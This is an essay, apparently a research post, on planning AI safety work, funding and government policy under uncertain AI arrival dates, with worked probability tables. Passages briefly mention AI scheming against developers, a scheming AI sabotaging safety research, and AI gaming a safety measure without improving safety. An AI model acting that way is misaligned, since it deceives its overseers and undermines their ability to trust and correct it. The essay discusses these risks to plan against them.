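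Work on slowing AI down is hard to place in such a count. It has to succeed before AI arrives, so it belongs with preparation for early arrival, but if it succeeds, AI arrives late and long-term projects have time to finish. On Taylor and MacAskill's figures, a delay from 2027 to 2035 would raise the value of the future by 29% to 54%, in addition to any reduction in takeover risk. That probably overstates the benefit of a pause. Their 2035 estimate describes a world where AI came later partly because it was harder to build, and so also improved more slowly once it could do its own research. After a pause, AI could still improve as suddenly as it would have in 2027, particularly if companies had stockpiled chips during the pause.

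## How should researchers and AI companies divide their work?

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Toby Ord imagines a town beside a volcano. Some experts think it could erupt within a year, while others expect ten years or more. Earthworks to divert the lava would take more than a year to build, so the town needs an evacuation plan now. But it should also start on the earthworks, in case there is time to finish them.

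AI safety work also includes quick and slow precautions. Ord's essay for Forethought lists the slow ones, including foundational research, PhDs, new organisations and new research fields. For the running example, the table shows the chance that work with each lead time produces results before transformative AI arrives.

| Lead time | Examples | Concentrated | Broad | Early peak, long tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
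| 1 year | Tests for dangerous abilities, software that monitors AI agents | Almost 100% | 92% | 88% |
| 4 years | A PhD, a programme of foundational research | 84% | 62% | 59% |
| 10 years | A new research field, a rise to senior office in government | 10% | 35% | 46% |

Four-year programmes are most likely to finish in time under the concentrated forecast, while new fields and institutions have a much better chance under the two forecasts with long tails. Quick work nearly always finishes in time, but its urgency depends on how likely AI is to arrive soon. If the chance of arrival within two years is only 0.3%, researchers can put off a six-month project until they know more about the AI they are preparing for, but if it is 20%, they need something ready soon. So quick work is most urgent for people with a broad forecast, or with a concentrated one whose median is much closer than six years.

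### What is best done early?

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) asked when each kind of work does the most good. The main reason to wait is what he calls nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing far in advance which work will be needed. Someone who spends a decade making one kind of AI safe may find that companies build a different kind, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway. The same effort made later would have been better matched to the danger.

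Other work gains from an early start. The sooner someone corrects a field that is heading in the wrong direction, the less effort is wasted. Training, better management and political influence bring benefits for longer if people acquire them early, and early recruits have more time to bring in others. Some research has to go through many stages in order, so extra people at the end can't make up for a late start. Ord was least sure of this last reason, because examples from business suggested a couple of years' notice was usually enough.

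He thought it plausible that research on a specific risk was worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later, while work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. He made an exception for early research that helps people decide what to work on or that makes the subject respectable enough to attract other academics.

The value of recruitment depends heavily on the shape of the forecast. Ord suggested that an hour of early movement building could produce a hundred hours of later work. At 20% growth a year, that takes about 25 years, and six years of growth gives only three hours. If growth stops when transformative AI arrives or after 25 years, whichever comes first, an hour of recruitment leads to about 4 hours of work on average under the concentrated forecast and about 20 under the broad one. Two-thirds of the broad forecast's average comes from futures in which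 transformative AI takes more than 25 years to arrive, so a recruiter who cares mainly about the next decade should largely ignore that average.

Ord relied on a survey in which the median expert expected human-level AI by 2040, then 26 years away. His own median for transformative AI is now 2038, 12 years away. The milestones differ, but the expected wait has shrunk by more than half. He had expected the best career advice to shift over the decades from movement building to gathering flexible resources, such as money and influence, and then to specialist technical work. By that reasoning, the field should already have moved a good part of its effort into direct research.

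### A plan for two or three years

Hobbhahn (2025), in *What's the short timeline plan?*, nearly reverses Ord's order. The plan assumes that AI can replace a top researcher at an AI company by 2027, that the company will accept a delay of at most three months, and that existing safety methods will improve steadily but without great breakthroughs.

Hobbhahn puts the work into two layers. Without the first, catastrophe would be very likely. It consists of:

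- keeping AI's written reasoning readable, and monitoring both the reasoning and the actions;
- *control*, meaning safeguards that work even if an AI is trying to defeat them;
- finding out when and why models *scheme*, or secretly work against their developers;
- tests of what models can do and tend to do;
- physical and computer security.

The second layer contains better versions of today's alignment training, research on how models work internally, openness about safety plans and a safety-first company culture. Hobbhahn wants fundamental research to continue but thinks it is too risky, with so little time, to rely on getting the fundamentals right first. Neither layer includes movement building, and one commenter pointed out that the plan also leaves out work to get the US government involved, since it assumes governments won't react in time.

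Some urgent work is slow, however. Hobbhahn doubts that companies could put the strictest recommended security in place within two or three years. Some measures may take years to develop, so they will be ready in time only if a company starts before they seem necessary. A planner should subtract each project's lead time from its deadline to find the latest date it can start, then begin with the project whose date comes first, which may well be the slowest one.

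Hobbhahn asks people with later medians to give the scenario at least a 10% chance, and thinks this is enough to require a plan. By that standard, the broad forecaster in the running example, who gives it a 30% chance within three years, needs Hobbhahn's plan, while the concentrated forecaster, who gives it 4%, does not.

### Which work should people leave to AI?

AI companies expect AI to do much of the safety research. Cotra describes this plan in *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan* (Wiblin, 2026). Once AI can automate AI research, companies would redirect much of its labour from making AI smarter to alignment, defences against cyberattacks and pandemics, and helping people make decisions.

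Part of this is already possible. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* distinguishes automating procedures that people have designed, which today's AI can often do, from automating research itself, including coming up with the ideas. The author is much more sceptical that current AI can do the second, but thinks researchers can prepare for systems that will.

If AI will soon do a task cheaply and well, a person who does it now mostly saves the price of the AI. The task is worth a person's time if someone will need the result before AI can supply it. As a rough rule,

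value of doing it now = (value of the result) × (chance that people need it before AI can supply it).

Suppose a new tool for examining the inside of a model would be worth 5 units, but there is only a 10% chance that people will need it before AI could build it. A test for scheming would be worth 2 units, with a 90% chance that people will need it before AI could build it. The expected value of building the tool today is then 0.5 units, compared with 1.8 for the test, even though the tool itself is more valuable.

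Tests for scheming do well under this rule because people need them to decide whether to trust the AI. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* defines deferring as letting AI do virtually all the work of building its successors, managing the risks and choosing the strategy. The AI must not be scheming, and it must do good work on vague, conceptual problems where people can't check the answers. It doesn't have to be perfect, because an AI that is good enough will help make the next generation more trustworthy, and the improvement can continue from there.

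Agreements between people should also come before the handover. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of agreements to share power after AGI, which may be feasible only before anyone has the advantage.

David Africa argues that as AI makes it easy to carry out research, the gains will go to senior researchers who are good at choosing directions, and that the field should stop funding extra capacity for implementation. His conclusion seems premature while OpenAI's agents still fail at more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. But it is a reasonable warning to someone about to spend four years learning to run routine experiments.

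People sometimes go further and call nearly all present safety research marginal, because AI will do so much more of it later. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* says this view has some logic but probably mostly reflects a lack of ideas. The two models in the title give very different estimates of how much present research matters. Suppose people do 1,000 researcher-years of safety work and AI later brings the total to 100,000. If AI's work is simply added to theirs, one more researcher-year today raises the total by 0.001%. If AI instead multiplies whatever people have done by 100, that year raises the total by 0.1%, the same as it would without AI.

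A good definition of the problem can make the work of thousands of AI researchers more valuable, whereas another batch of experiments mostly adds its own results. Nobody can sort projects perfectly this way, because it is hard to predict which skills AI will acquire first, and researchers often find the right concepts only by running experiments. *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* suggests that how well the future goes may depend to a meaningful degree on the choice of which directions to speed up with AI labour.

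### What if the help comes too late?

Cotra thinks there may be only about 12 months between the automation of AI research and superintelligence that nobody can control. AI might be good at AI research but bad at everything else, in which case people would get six months' warning and no useful help. A scheming AI would have reason to sabotage the safety work. According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, no company had committed to a number for how much AI labour it would redirect, although competition would pressure each one to redirect very little.

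The size of that commitment matters. In Hobbhahn's plan, AI does 100 years' worth of human safety research in less than a year. If progress grows with the square root of labour, as in Cotra's estimate for AI research, a company that gives safety a tenth of the AI labour needed for that plan would get about 32 years' worth. If the research has to go through many stages in order, the company could get much less.

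Redwood Research is more hopeful about the final stage. Its post puts the chance that AI would manage the remaining risks at better than 90%, given perhaps a month's lead over outside threats and a good start by people on making the AI trustworthy. The AI could also gain more time, for example by negotiating with rivals. But the post calls deferring to AI in a rush hugely risky, and considers more time for safety work far better. Its optimism assumes a successful handover, which is the step that much of Cotra's worry is about.

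A late arrival date wouldn't by itself solve this problem. If AI research is fully automated in 2040, the following 12 months could be just as rushed as if this had happened in 2028. The extra years help only if people use them for preparations that AI can't speed up. Cotra would start with stockpiles of protective equipment, vaccine factories and systems for detecting new diseases. She would also start early on ideas that take years to become familiar, such as a US–China treaty to slow AI down. Another early task would be getting governments to use AI, so that regulators can keep up with the companies.

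### Should each person hedge?

A field that takes the whole forecast seriously needs people preparing for 2028 and people preparing for 2040. Ord doesn't think each person has to do both. He thinks those who can achieve something now should carry on, and those with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years shouldn't give it up because AI might arrive before they finish. In a May 2026 interview, Benjamin Todd similarly argues that not everyone should bet on the earliest date, since a new graduate and a senior government official have very different opportunities.

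Splitting one's time also delays each project. A two-year project takes four years at half time, which cuts its chance of finishing before transformative AI from 80% to 62% under the broad forecast. This matters because many projects are worth little until they are complete.

Nobody assigns people to prepare for different AI arrival dates, so if they all read the same alarming forecast and specialise accordingly, the field ends up prepared for only one date. Someone who can't tell what others are doing has a reason to prefer skills that would be useful at several dates.

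Someone who knows how many people are already preparing for each period can apply the portfolio rule from earlier and divide the period's probability by that number. Suppose that in a field of 100 people, 60 are preparing for arrival before year 3, 30 for years 3 to 10, and 10 for later. Under the broad forecast, the next person adds seven times as much by preparing for late arrival as for early arrival (35/10 against 30/60), so early arrival would need seven times the leverage to match. Under the concentrated forecast, the next person adds most by preparing for years 3 to 10. Personal skills can easily outweigh these ratios, but the calculation shows why a person's best specialism needn't match the arrival date they think most likely.

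### Company dates

OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028, about 15 months away. Todd reports that Jack Clark of Anthropic gives a 60% chance that AI research will be automated by the end of 2028, and says he has heard similar expectations from people at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to Ord's Forethought essay, Amodei said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.

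OpenAI's date is a goal, while Clark's and Amodei's are forecasts. A company can reasonably aim for a date it expects to miss, but its safety staff can't assume it will miss. OpenAI should therefore already be working on any precaution that takes longer than 15 months and that it needs before it has an automated researcher.

### Thresholds instead of dates

Companies can also tie precautions to what their AI can do. In a *safety framework*, a company names a dangerous ability, chooses a test for it, and promises to take certain precautions once a model reaches a threshold on the test. People who disagree by decades about when a model will reach the threshold can still agree on where to set it.

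A good threshold for starting a precaution would be particularly useful to someone with a broad forecast, who would otherwise have to guess when to start. Suppose a precaution takes two years and a company wants at most a 10% chance of finishing too late. Under the concentrated forecast, it can wait about a year and a half before starting. Under the broad forecast, even if it starts today, it has a 20% chance of finishing too late, but it also has an 18% chance of finishing at least 18 years early.

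For the threshold to work, the warning must come early enough:

time from threshold to danger > time to notice + time to put the precaution in place.

Suppose a company wants to protect its *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained AI, from theft by a foreign government. The protection takes 24 months to build, and the company needs it before AI can do tasks that take a person a year, or about 2,000 hours, with 80% reliability, the level Kokotajlo chose in the spring as the mark of an automated coder. The company sets its threshold for starting work at a sixteenth of that, 125 hours, and tests its models every three months. Because a test could come up to three months after the models cross the threshold, they have to cross it at least 27 months before AI reaches the 2,000-hour level.

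From 125 hours to 2,000 is four doublings. How much warning they give depends on the doubling time.

| Doubling time of task length | Warning | Protection is ready |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days (the long-run trend) | 28 months | Just in time |
| 135 days (2025) | 18 months | 9 months late |
| 4 months (Kokotajlo's estimate in spring 2026) | 16 months | 11 months late |

A company that uses a threshold doesn't have to forecast when AI will reach it, but it still has to forecast how fast AI will progress. A framework that was sound when task length was doubling every 210 days would have failed by the spring of 2026. It could fail even on that slower trend, because the warning would shrink from 28 months to 21 if AI made progress twice as fast after the second doubling.

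The company could promise to stop development until the protection is ready. That would work if it kept the promise long enough, but the three-month delay that Hobbhahn allows would cover only part of the 11-month gap. Alternatively, it could lower the threshold. At four months per doubling, 27 months of warning requires seven doublings, which puts the threshold at about 16 hours, or two working days.

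Low thresholds bring false alarms, because a model that passes an easy test may be far from dangerous. Cotra notes that even a perfect score on today's benchmarks wouldn't show that an AI could take over the world. She considers faster discovery inside the companies a much clearer signal, but a very late one. If it came 12 months before the danger and companies reported it every three months, it would leave nine months for precautions. She also wants companies to publish their best internal scores on a fixed schedule instead of waiting for a product release, since an unreleased model could already be speeding up their research.

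A company that can't find a signal that is both early and clear should start its slowest precautions without one. AI reached 80% reliability on three-hour tasks in April 2026. If the length of tasks it can complete at that reliability keeps doubling every four months, it will reach 2,000 hours around mid-2029. The company in the example would finish its protection about six months before that point if it started this month, but about 11 months after it if it waited for the 125-hour threshold.

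## How should funders spread their money over time?

A funder who delays a grant can earn a return on the money and later spend it on projects that people understand better. But most of what the money could buy to prepare for transformative AI loses its value if transformative AI arrives first.

### When does waiting pay?

Suppose that a dollar kept for a year can do 1 + *g* times as much good, unless transformative AI arrives during the year, in which case it does none. If the yearly chance of arrival is *h*, waiting pays only if

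(1 + *g*) × (1 − *h*) > 1,

which means that *g* has to exceed *h*/(1 − *h*). When *h* is small, this is nearly *h* itself, so waiting a year pays only if growth in the money's usefulness exceeds the yearly chance of arrival. A 10% chance requires 11% growth. The concentrated forecast's 26% chance for 2032 requires 35%.

A fund's money can grow faster than the good it can do. A fund might return 15% in a year, but if other donors fund the best projects in the meantime, each of its dollars buys less. Learning which projects work can make each dollar buy more.

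The table shows the expected usefulness of a dollar under the running example's three forecasts if usefulness grows by 10% a year. A dollar spent today counts as 1.

| Years held | Concentrated | Broad | Early peak, long tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.01 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 1.28 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 1.09 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.90 | 1.20 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 1.19 | 2.55 |

The concentrated forecaster should hold the dollar for three years and then spend it, because the yearly chance of arrival jumps from 4% in 2029 to 12% in 2030. For the broad forecaster, timing hardly matters during the first ten years. The early-peak forecaster should either spend now or wait until well after the peak, and does worst by waiting five years. A funder who looks only one year ahead would miss the option of waiting until after the peak. I would not give that option much weight, though, since few funders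 could keep the usefulness of their money growing by 10% a year for decades.

These dates apply to grants that produce results immediately. If a grant takes two years to do so, the concentrated forecaster should make it at the end of 2027.

A large funder also has to consider diminishing returns. Suppose each year's spending has logarithmic returns, as in the portfolio rule, and counts only if transformative AI has not arrived by the start of that year. The funder then wants to maximise the sum over all years of

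(survival probability) × ln(spending).

The best plan sets aside today's money for each year in proportion to the survival probability. The investment return drops out, because a higher return gives the funder more money later but makes each later dollar do proportionately less. For a funder who plans to spend everything within twenty years, the shares are:

| | 2027–2029 | 2030–2036 | 2037–2046 |
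|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 43% | 53% | 4% |
| Broad | 31% | 41% | 29% |
| Early peak, long tail | 25% | 35% | 40% |

All three forecasters should spend at least about a quarter of their money by the end of 2029. They differ most over how much to keep for after 2036.

### Cook and Corlouer's model

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a more detailed model. A single funder controls all the money for AI safety and each year divides it between research, influence over AI development, and savings. Research and influence accumulate into "preparedness", and the chance that AGI goes well rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve. A computer then searches for the spending schedule that maximises the sum over all years of

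(chance that AGI arrives that year) × (chance that it goes well, given preparedness by then),

with a 2% yearly discount for other catastrophes.

The funder starts with $4 billion, which grows by 20% a year at first and eventually by 8.5% a year. Doubling a year's research spending produces only 23% more research, and doubling spending on influence produces 15% more influence. Influence also fades, with a half-life of about 2.8 years. The table gives the average share of capital to spend each year from 2022 to 2030.

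| Chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022 | AGI median 2030 | AGI median 2040 | AGI median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| 10% | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| 4% | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

Funders at the time were spending at most 3%. With a 2030 median (middle row), the best schedule made success 39% more likely than spending 4% every year. With a 2050 median (bottom row), it made success less than 2% more likely, so the timing of grants mattered much less.

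The columns differ in shape as well as date. Cook and Corlouer fitted a lognormal to two points for each forecast, and the 2030 forecast has a log-spread of about 0.7, compared with 1.1 for the 2040 one. So the table can't show how much of the higher spending comes from the earlier median rather than the narrower spread. These curves also put very little probability on the first few years.

The S-shaped curve explains why a harder problem raises spending in the first column and lowers it in the others. A funder far from the steep part of the curve gains little from a small improvement. If it has decades, it can save until it can afford to reach the steep part, but if it has only eight years, it has to try immediately. If the chance of success today is only 0.1%, even a funder whose median AGI date is 2030 may do best to save for the possibility that AGI comes late.

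In a second version of the model, the most intense spending begins after the modal arrival date. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* wondered whether this result was a reason to reject the model. I think the result follows from the assumed growth, which starts at 40% a year. With 40% growth, the concentrated forecaster would wait until the end of 2032 under the spend-or-save rule, also after the mode.

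When Cook and Corlouer allowed for uncertainty about nearly all the inputs, the best constant rate was only 4–6% a year, and the best two-stage plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a simpler model, which it says isn't correct. In that model the best rate never exceeds 5%, even with early AGI, though the model also gives some value to money left over at the end. With results this far apart, 30% is hard to defend as a precise target, but both models favour spending more than funders did in 2022.

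Several inputs are now badly out of date. The $4 billion was based on an estimate of the effective altruism movement's wealth, more than half of which belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX went bankrupt the following month. Other donors have since become far richer. In the model, starting with ten times as much money raises the chance of success from 32% to 67% and makes the recommended spending rate much higher. The Metaculus median for AGI was 2040 then and 2033 by February 2026, which is another reason to spend faster. The model leaves out AI workers, research that other people pay for, and any chance that spending could delay AGI.

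### Why is it hard to spend quickly?

If advanced AI arrives early, a funder can run out of good people to support before it runs out of money. By Cook and Corlouer's figures, doubling the research produced in a year takes ten times the money, and doubling the influence takes 32 times. A funder who spreads a fixed sum evenly over five years therefore gets about three times as much research as one who waits until the danger is obvious and spends it all in the last year.

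*we need unhobbled donors* makes a similar case for giving early. Organisations may need years to earn the trust of policymakers and AI companies. Early donors can also influence which policies advocates push for. If AI arrives soon, donors who are only now becoming rich may not be ready in time, so existing donors may be the only ones able to fund this work.

Some kinds of spending need fewer specialists. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* gives the example of politics, which took in about $20 billion in the 2026 US elections. That shows politics can absorb large sums, but a donor still needs people who can tell which candidates would handle AI well.

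### Should funders save for AI workers?

In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss the case for saving most philanthropic money to spend during an intelligence explosion. Investments might have grown 10- to 100-fold by then. AI could also remove the shortage of people, because a funder could have research done by as many AI systems as it could afford. These systems could work on biodefence, computer security or neglected theoretical subjects such as population ethics. MacAskill and Davidson think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

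According to Manifund, MacAskill's draft suggested that a large donor might give about 5% of its present budget before the end of 2029. Manifund thinks 30–50% would be better, which is close to the 25–43% in the table of shares above. That table assumes money is useless after transformative AI arrives. MacAskill could accept any of the three forecasts and still prefer 5%, because he expects money to be most useful when AI can do the work.

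Saving a dollar for AI labour beats giving it now if

(chance of using it in time) × (growth of the fund) × (good per dollar then, relative to now) > 1.

If the fund grows tenfold and a dollar does as much good later as it does now, saving is better when the chance of using the money in time is above 10%. Manifund replies that many future donors already own AI shares, so their money will grow too. In its example, a donor who gives $1 billion this year provides half of the year's philanthropic funding. After tenfold growth, the donor has $10 billion, but other donors are giving $1 trillion a year. With logarithmic returns, if everyone's giving grows tenfold, each dollar does a tenth as much good. This cancels the fund's growth, so saving does less good than giving now unless the donor is certain to use the money in time.

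The case for saving therefore depends on funders being able to spend huge sums on AI labour without the usual diminishing returns. That seems plausible for finding and fixing security flaws, where extra workers can search more code, but less so for deciding what a good agreement between governments would contain.

Compute may also be scarce when funders most want it. They would have to compete for it with AI companies that could use the same chips to speed up research, and chip production can't expand quickly. If AI shares and the price of compute both rose tenfold, a fund invested in those shares could buy no more compute than it can today, though it could run better AI on that compute. A funder could reduce this risk by contracting for compute in advance, provided the supplier honoured the contract during an intelligence explosion.

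The period might be too short as well. Ajeya Cotra estimates about 12 months between automated AI research and uncontrollable superintelligence, which would leave little time to sell assets, choose projects and check the results. Cook and Corlouer included a "fire alarm" in their model, a period when funders know that AGI is close. They found that being able to spend 10% of the money over six months made the outcome 36% better, and 20% over a year made it 56% better. I wouldn't rely on these figures, because the model raises spending to a different power during the alarm, so the results depend on whether the user enters money in dollars or millions of dollars.

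Cook later guessed that money will probably be useless after superintelligence, which favours giving faster. Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted by a reader of a forum copy of *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, thinks anyone who expects an intelligence explosion soon should spend down their philanthropic money as quickly as possible. MacAskill himself worries that good philanthropy may require learning from successive real-world attempts, which no amount of AI labour could speed up. Manifund adds that giving AI hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment looks a lot like letting AI take over.

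Funders could start buying AI labour now to find out how well it works. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, a personal proposal by a member of Apollo Research, sets out three stages. The first grant might be $5 million, including $3 million for compute. If the team shows that more spending produces more safety on an agreed measure, it gets $14 million and then, after another success, $108 million. The AI might learn to score well on the measure without making anything safer. The author accepts this and says funders should then probably stop that programme. Such a failure at the first stage would cost $5 million, far less than one discovered while spending a multibillion-dollar reserve during an intelligence explosion. I find this approach more convincing than spending everything now or holding nearly everything back, because even a cautious saver needs to know whether AI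 labour can put the money to good use.

### Should funders own AI shares?

*Mission hedging* means holding assets that gain value in the scenarios where money is most needed. Someone who wants to prevent disasters from early AI might buy shares in AI companies, which should do well if AI advances quickly.

For example, suppose there is a 30% chance that AI arrives early. AI shares become worth 2.4 times as much if it does and 0.4 times as much if it doesn't, so on average they gain nothing. If a dollar does three times as much good when AI arrives early as when it doesn't, the shares do about 50% more good than cash. But if a dollar does only half as much good when AI arrives early, perhaps because there is nobody left to hire, the shares do 25% less good than cash.

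Forethought's argument that large funders have more leverage if AI arrives later therefore weakens the case for this hedge. Forethought also notes that shares in today's leading AI companies are most valuable if AI arrives early, since over a longer period valuations could crash or other companies could take the lead. The shares would then be worth most when a large funder had the least time to spend the money, and least when ten-year projects needed support and had time to finish. Someone who expects to spend a reserve on AI labour has a better reason to own them.

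In November 2026, METR's evidence of faster progress led Eli Lifland and colleagues to move their forecasts earlier. Yet the PHLX, an index of chip shares, lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to the financial site 24/7 Wall St. Share prices also depend on borrowing costs, politics and what investors already expected, so they can fall while the early arrival of advanced AI becomes more likely. Two months is a short test of whether chip shares rise as forecasts move earlier, but a funder that had to sell shares then to pay its grantees would still have taken the loss.

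*nightsky81's Shortform* (2026) relays a CNBC report from July that Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI-focused hedge fund had to sell its public shares after heavy losses. A fund that has to sell when prices are down can't benefit from a later recovery, even if it was right about AI.

Before Anthropic went public, Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One respondent said that the AI model Claude had estimated 10%, but that their own guess would have been higher. A fund with 90% of its money in these companies' shares would keep 28% of its value if the shares fell by 80%. A respondent suggested that this loss might be acceptable because funding would be much less valuable after such a crash. That could be true of funding for emergency preparations, but someone with a broad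 timeline forecast would still want to train researchers and build institutions.

Owning AI shares also creates a conflict of interest. Bass (2026), a critic of Anthropic, says that Good Ventures, Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, holds Anthropic stock that grew from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months. On those figures, the hedge worked very well. But Bass argues that METR can't evaluate Anthropic independently because METR's funders depend on this money. He even says that METR is on Anthropic's payroll.

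A funder's investments don't establish the payroll claim, and METR has publicly criticised the evidence in an Anthropic risk report. But there would still be a conflict of interest, since a harsh evaluation could reduce the wealth that pays for later evaluations. Stan (2026) argues more generally in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI now depends on AI companies' valuations. Funders could reduce this dependence by giving evaluators several years' budget in cash. Donors could also hand control of their giving to someone else, as MacAskill and Mia Taylor suggest in Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), though the new managers would need to sell the shares to remove the conflict.

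### What are large funders doing?

Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, is looking for more AI safety projects to fund. *Project Tailwind*, its 2026 call for people to launch ambitious initiatives, opens with "The world is not ready for transformative AI" and asks founders to work on critical problems that nobody has taken responsibility for. This fits the view that good organisations are scarcer than money. Funding these projects now also gives an early start to work that money can't speed up later.

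Much more money may be coming. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, according to Stan. His projection assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would go public. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Anthropic has now done so, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that valuation, into a public benefit fund. Only part of this money will go to AI safety, because donors are also interested in causes such as global health and animal welfare.

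The founders have promised how much they will give, but the spend-or-save rule is about when to give it. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Under the broad forecast, transformative AI has about a 2% chance of arriving before the end of April 2027. If these new donors then take until the end of 2028 to find good projects, the chance that it arrives before they give rises to 20%.

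Donors who already have cash can give before the new money arrives, and they have a reason to do so whatever the shape of their forecast. If the new money doubles a field's annual funding, logarithmic returns imply that each dollar given afterwards will do half as much good. A fund that waits would have to double in value by then to do the same amount of good. But Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* warned early in 2026 that a burst AI bubble could shrink Anthropic's valuation before the donations happen. A funder who speeds up its giving should therefore keep enough money outside AI shares to support its existing grantees for a year or two if the new money doesn't come.

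## What should governments do when the date is unknown?

Toby Ord writes in an essay for Forethought that officials who hear that transformative AI could arrive next year or in thirty years tend to make one of two mistakes. Some pick whichever date in the range suits them. Ord compares them to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and who carries on as if it won't because the experts also consider no eruption credible. Others put off the decision until the experts agree. Ord doubts they will agree before AI is transforming the world, and by then a government will have only crude options left.

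Nothing can be said for picking a convenient date. Waiting is different, because it is sometimes the right choice.

### When is it worth waiting?

A government that waits for evidence saves money if a measure turns out to be unnecessary, but it loses the benefit if AI arrives first. Suppose a measure costs *C* and prevents harm worth *B* if transformative AI arrives within three years, and does nothing otherwise. Let *p* be the chance of arrival within three years, and *q* the share of those cases in which the evidence comes too late. Waiting for conclusive evidence is better than acting now if

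*C* × (1 − *p*(1 − *q*)) > *p* × *q* × *B*.

The left side is the spending the government expects to save, and the right side is the benefit it expects to lose. The table applies this to the running example, assuming that *B* is 10 and that the measure works as soon as the government adopts it.

| Forecast and cost of the measure | Act now | Wait for a one-year study | Wait for a two-year study |
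|---|---|---|---|
| Broad, cost 1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Broad, cost 3 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Concentrated, cost 1 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Concentrated, cost 3 | −2.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Under the broad forecast, the government should adopt the cheap measure now, since waiting two years for a study would lose more than half of its value, but it should wait a year before adopting the expensive one. Under the concentrated forecast, it should wait on both measures, because AI is very unlikely to arrive during the study.

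The table overstates the value of waiting because it assumes a study could settle when AI will arrive, which no study can do. A real study might move the estimated chance of arrival within three years from 30% to either 20% or 40%. The cheap measure is worth adopting whenever that chance exceeds 10%, so neither result would change the decision, and the government has no reason to wait. The expensive measure is worth adopting only above 30%, so that decision would depend on the study's result.

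Some measures produce evidence while they are in force. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the approach as starting with transparency and building the evidence for later regulation. According to a bill analysis for the California Legislature, developers must also send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI, normally every three months. From 2027, the state must produce an anonymised yearly report on incidents. A yearly report is slow for this field. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every four months, as Kokotajlo estimated in the spring, it grows eightfold between reports.

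### Does policy need a better forecast?

Some people think that governments already know enough about timing. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. In *Enough about AI timelines* (2025), she argues that the danger has been clearly too great and too close for at least two years. She thinks a policy is too fragile if it needs revising whenever forecasts move. One commenter agreed, saying that a country facing 90% unemployment needs the same policies whether that is five years away or seven.

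An OpenAI policy researcher had made a similar argument in *Why AGI timeline research discourse might be overrated*. Plans for AGI in one year should differ from plans for AGI in a hundred, but over a more reasonable range, most of the necessary work is the same. It includes improving risk assessment, coordinating between developers and getting regulation started. The researcher's colleagues had been confident, correctly, that AI would get much better at language and images between 2020 and 2022, but knowing this in advance didn't help them prepare very much. People still had to examine each system once it existed and alert everyone who had ignored the forecasts.

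The commenter tlevin replied to Elmore that a narrower range of dates would show which US administration will make the most important decisions, and therefore whom everyone should try to persuade. Here is the running example by presidential term.

| Arrival | Concentrated | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 0.4% | 20% |
| Next term, 2029–2033 | 50% | 30% |
| Following term, 2033–2037 | 39% | 15% |
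| Later | 10% | 35% |

Someone with the concentrated forecast can mostly plan for future administrations, while someone with the broad forecast has to work with the present one and also prepare for presidents who aren't yet known. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project also disagree about how likely the automated coder is to arrive under the present administration. Kokotajlo's August forecast puts the chance of it arriving before January 2029 at more than three in four, while Halstead's puts it at one in two.

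So tlevin is right about political strategy. Better forecasts also matter for very large spending, as a commenter on the OpenAI researcher's essay pointed out, because doubling the chance of AGI within ten years can double the value of a precaution. They matter much less for cheap laws that a government should pass under any of these forecasts.

### Three rules for choosing

Suppose a government can adopt only one of three policies. Strict licensing would take effect quickly, but would become a burden if AI took decades to arrive. New institutions would need years to become effective. Reporting and testing would do a moderate amount of good whenever AI arrived. The scores in the table are invented and show each policy's benefits minus its costs.

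| Policy | Before year 3 | Years 3 to 10 | After year 10 | Expected value, concentrated | Expected value, broad | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict licensing | 60 | 80 | 10 | 72 | 50 | 90 |
| New institutions | 10 | 50 | 100 | 53 | 55 | 50 |
| Reporting and testing | 35 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 39 | 60 |

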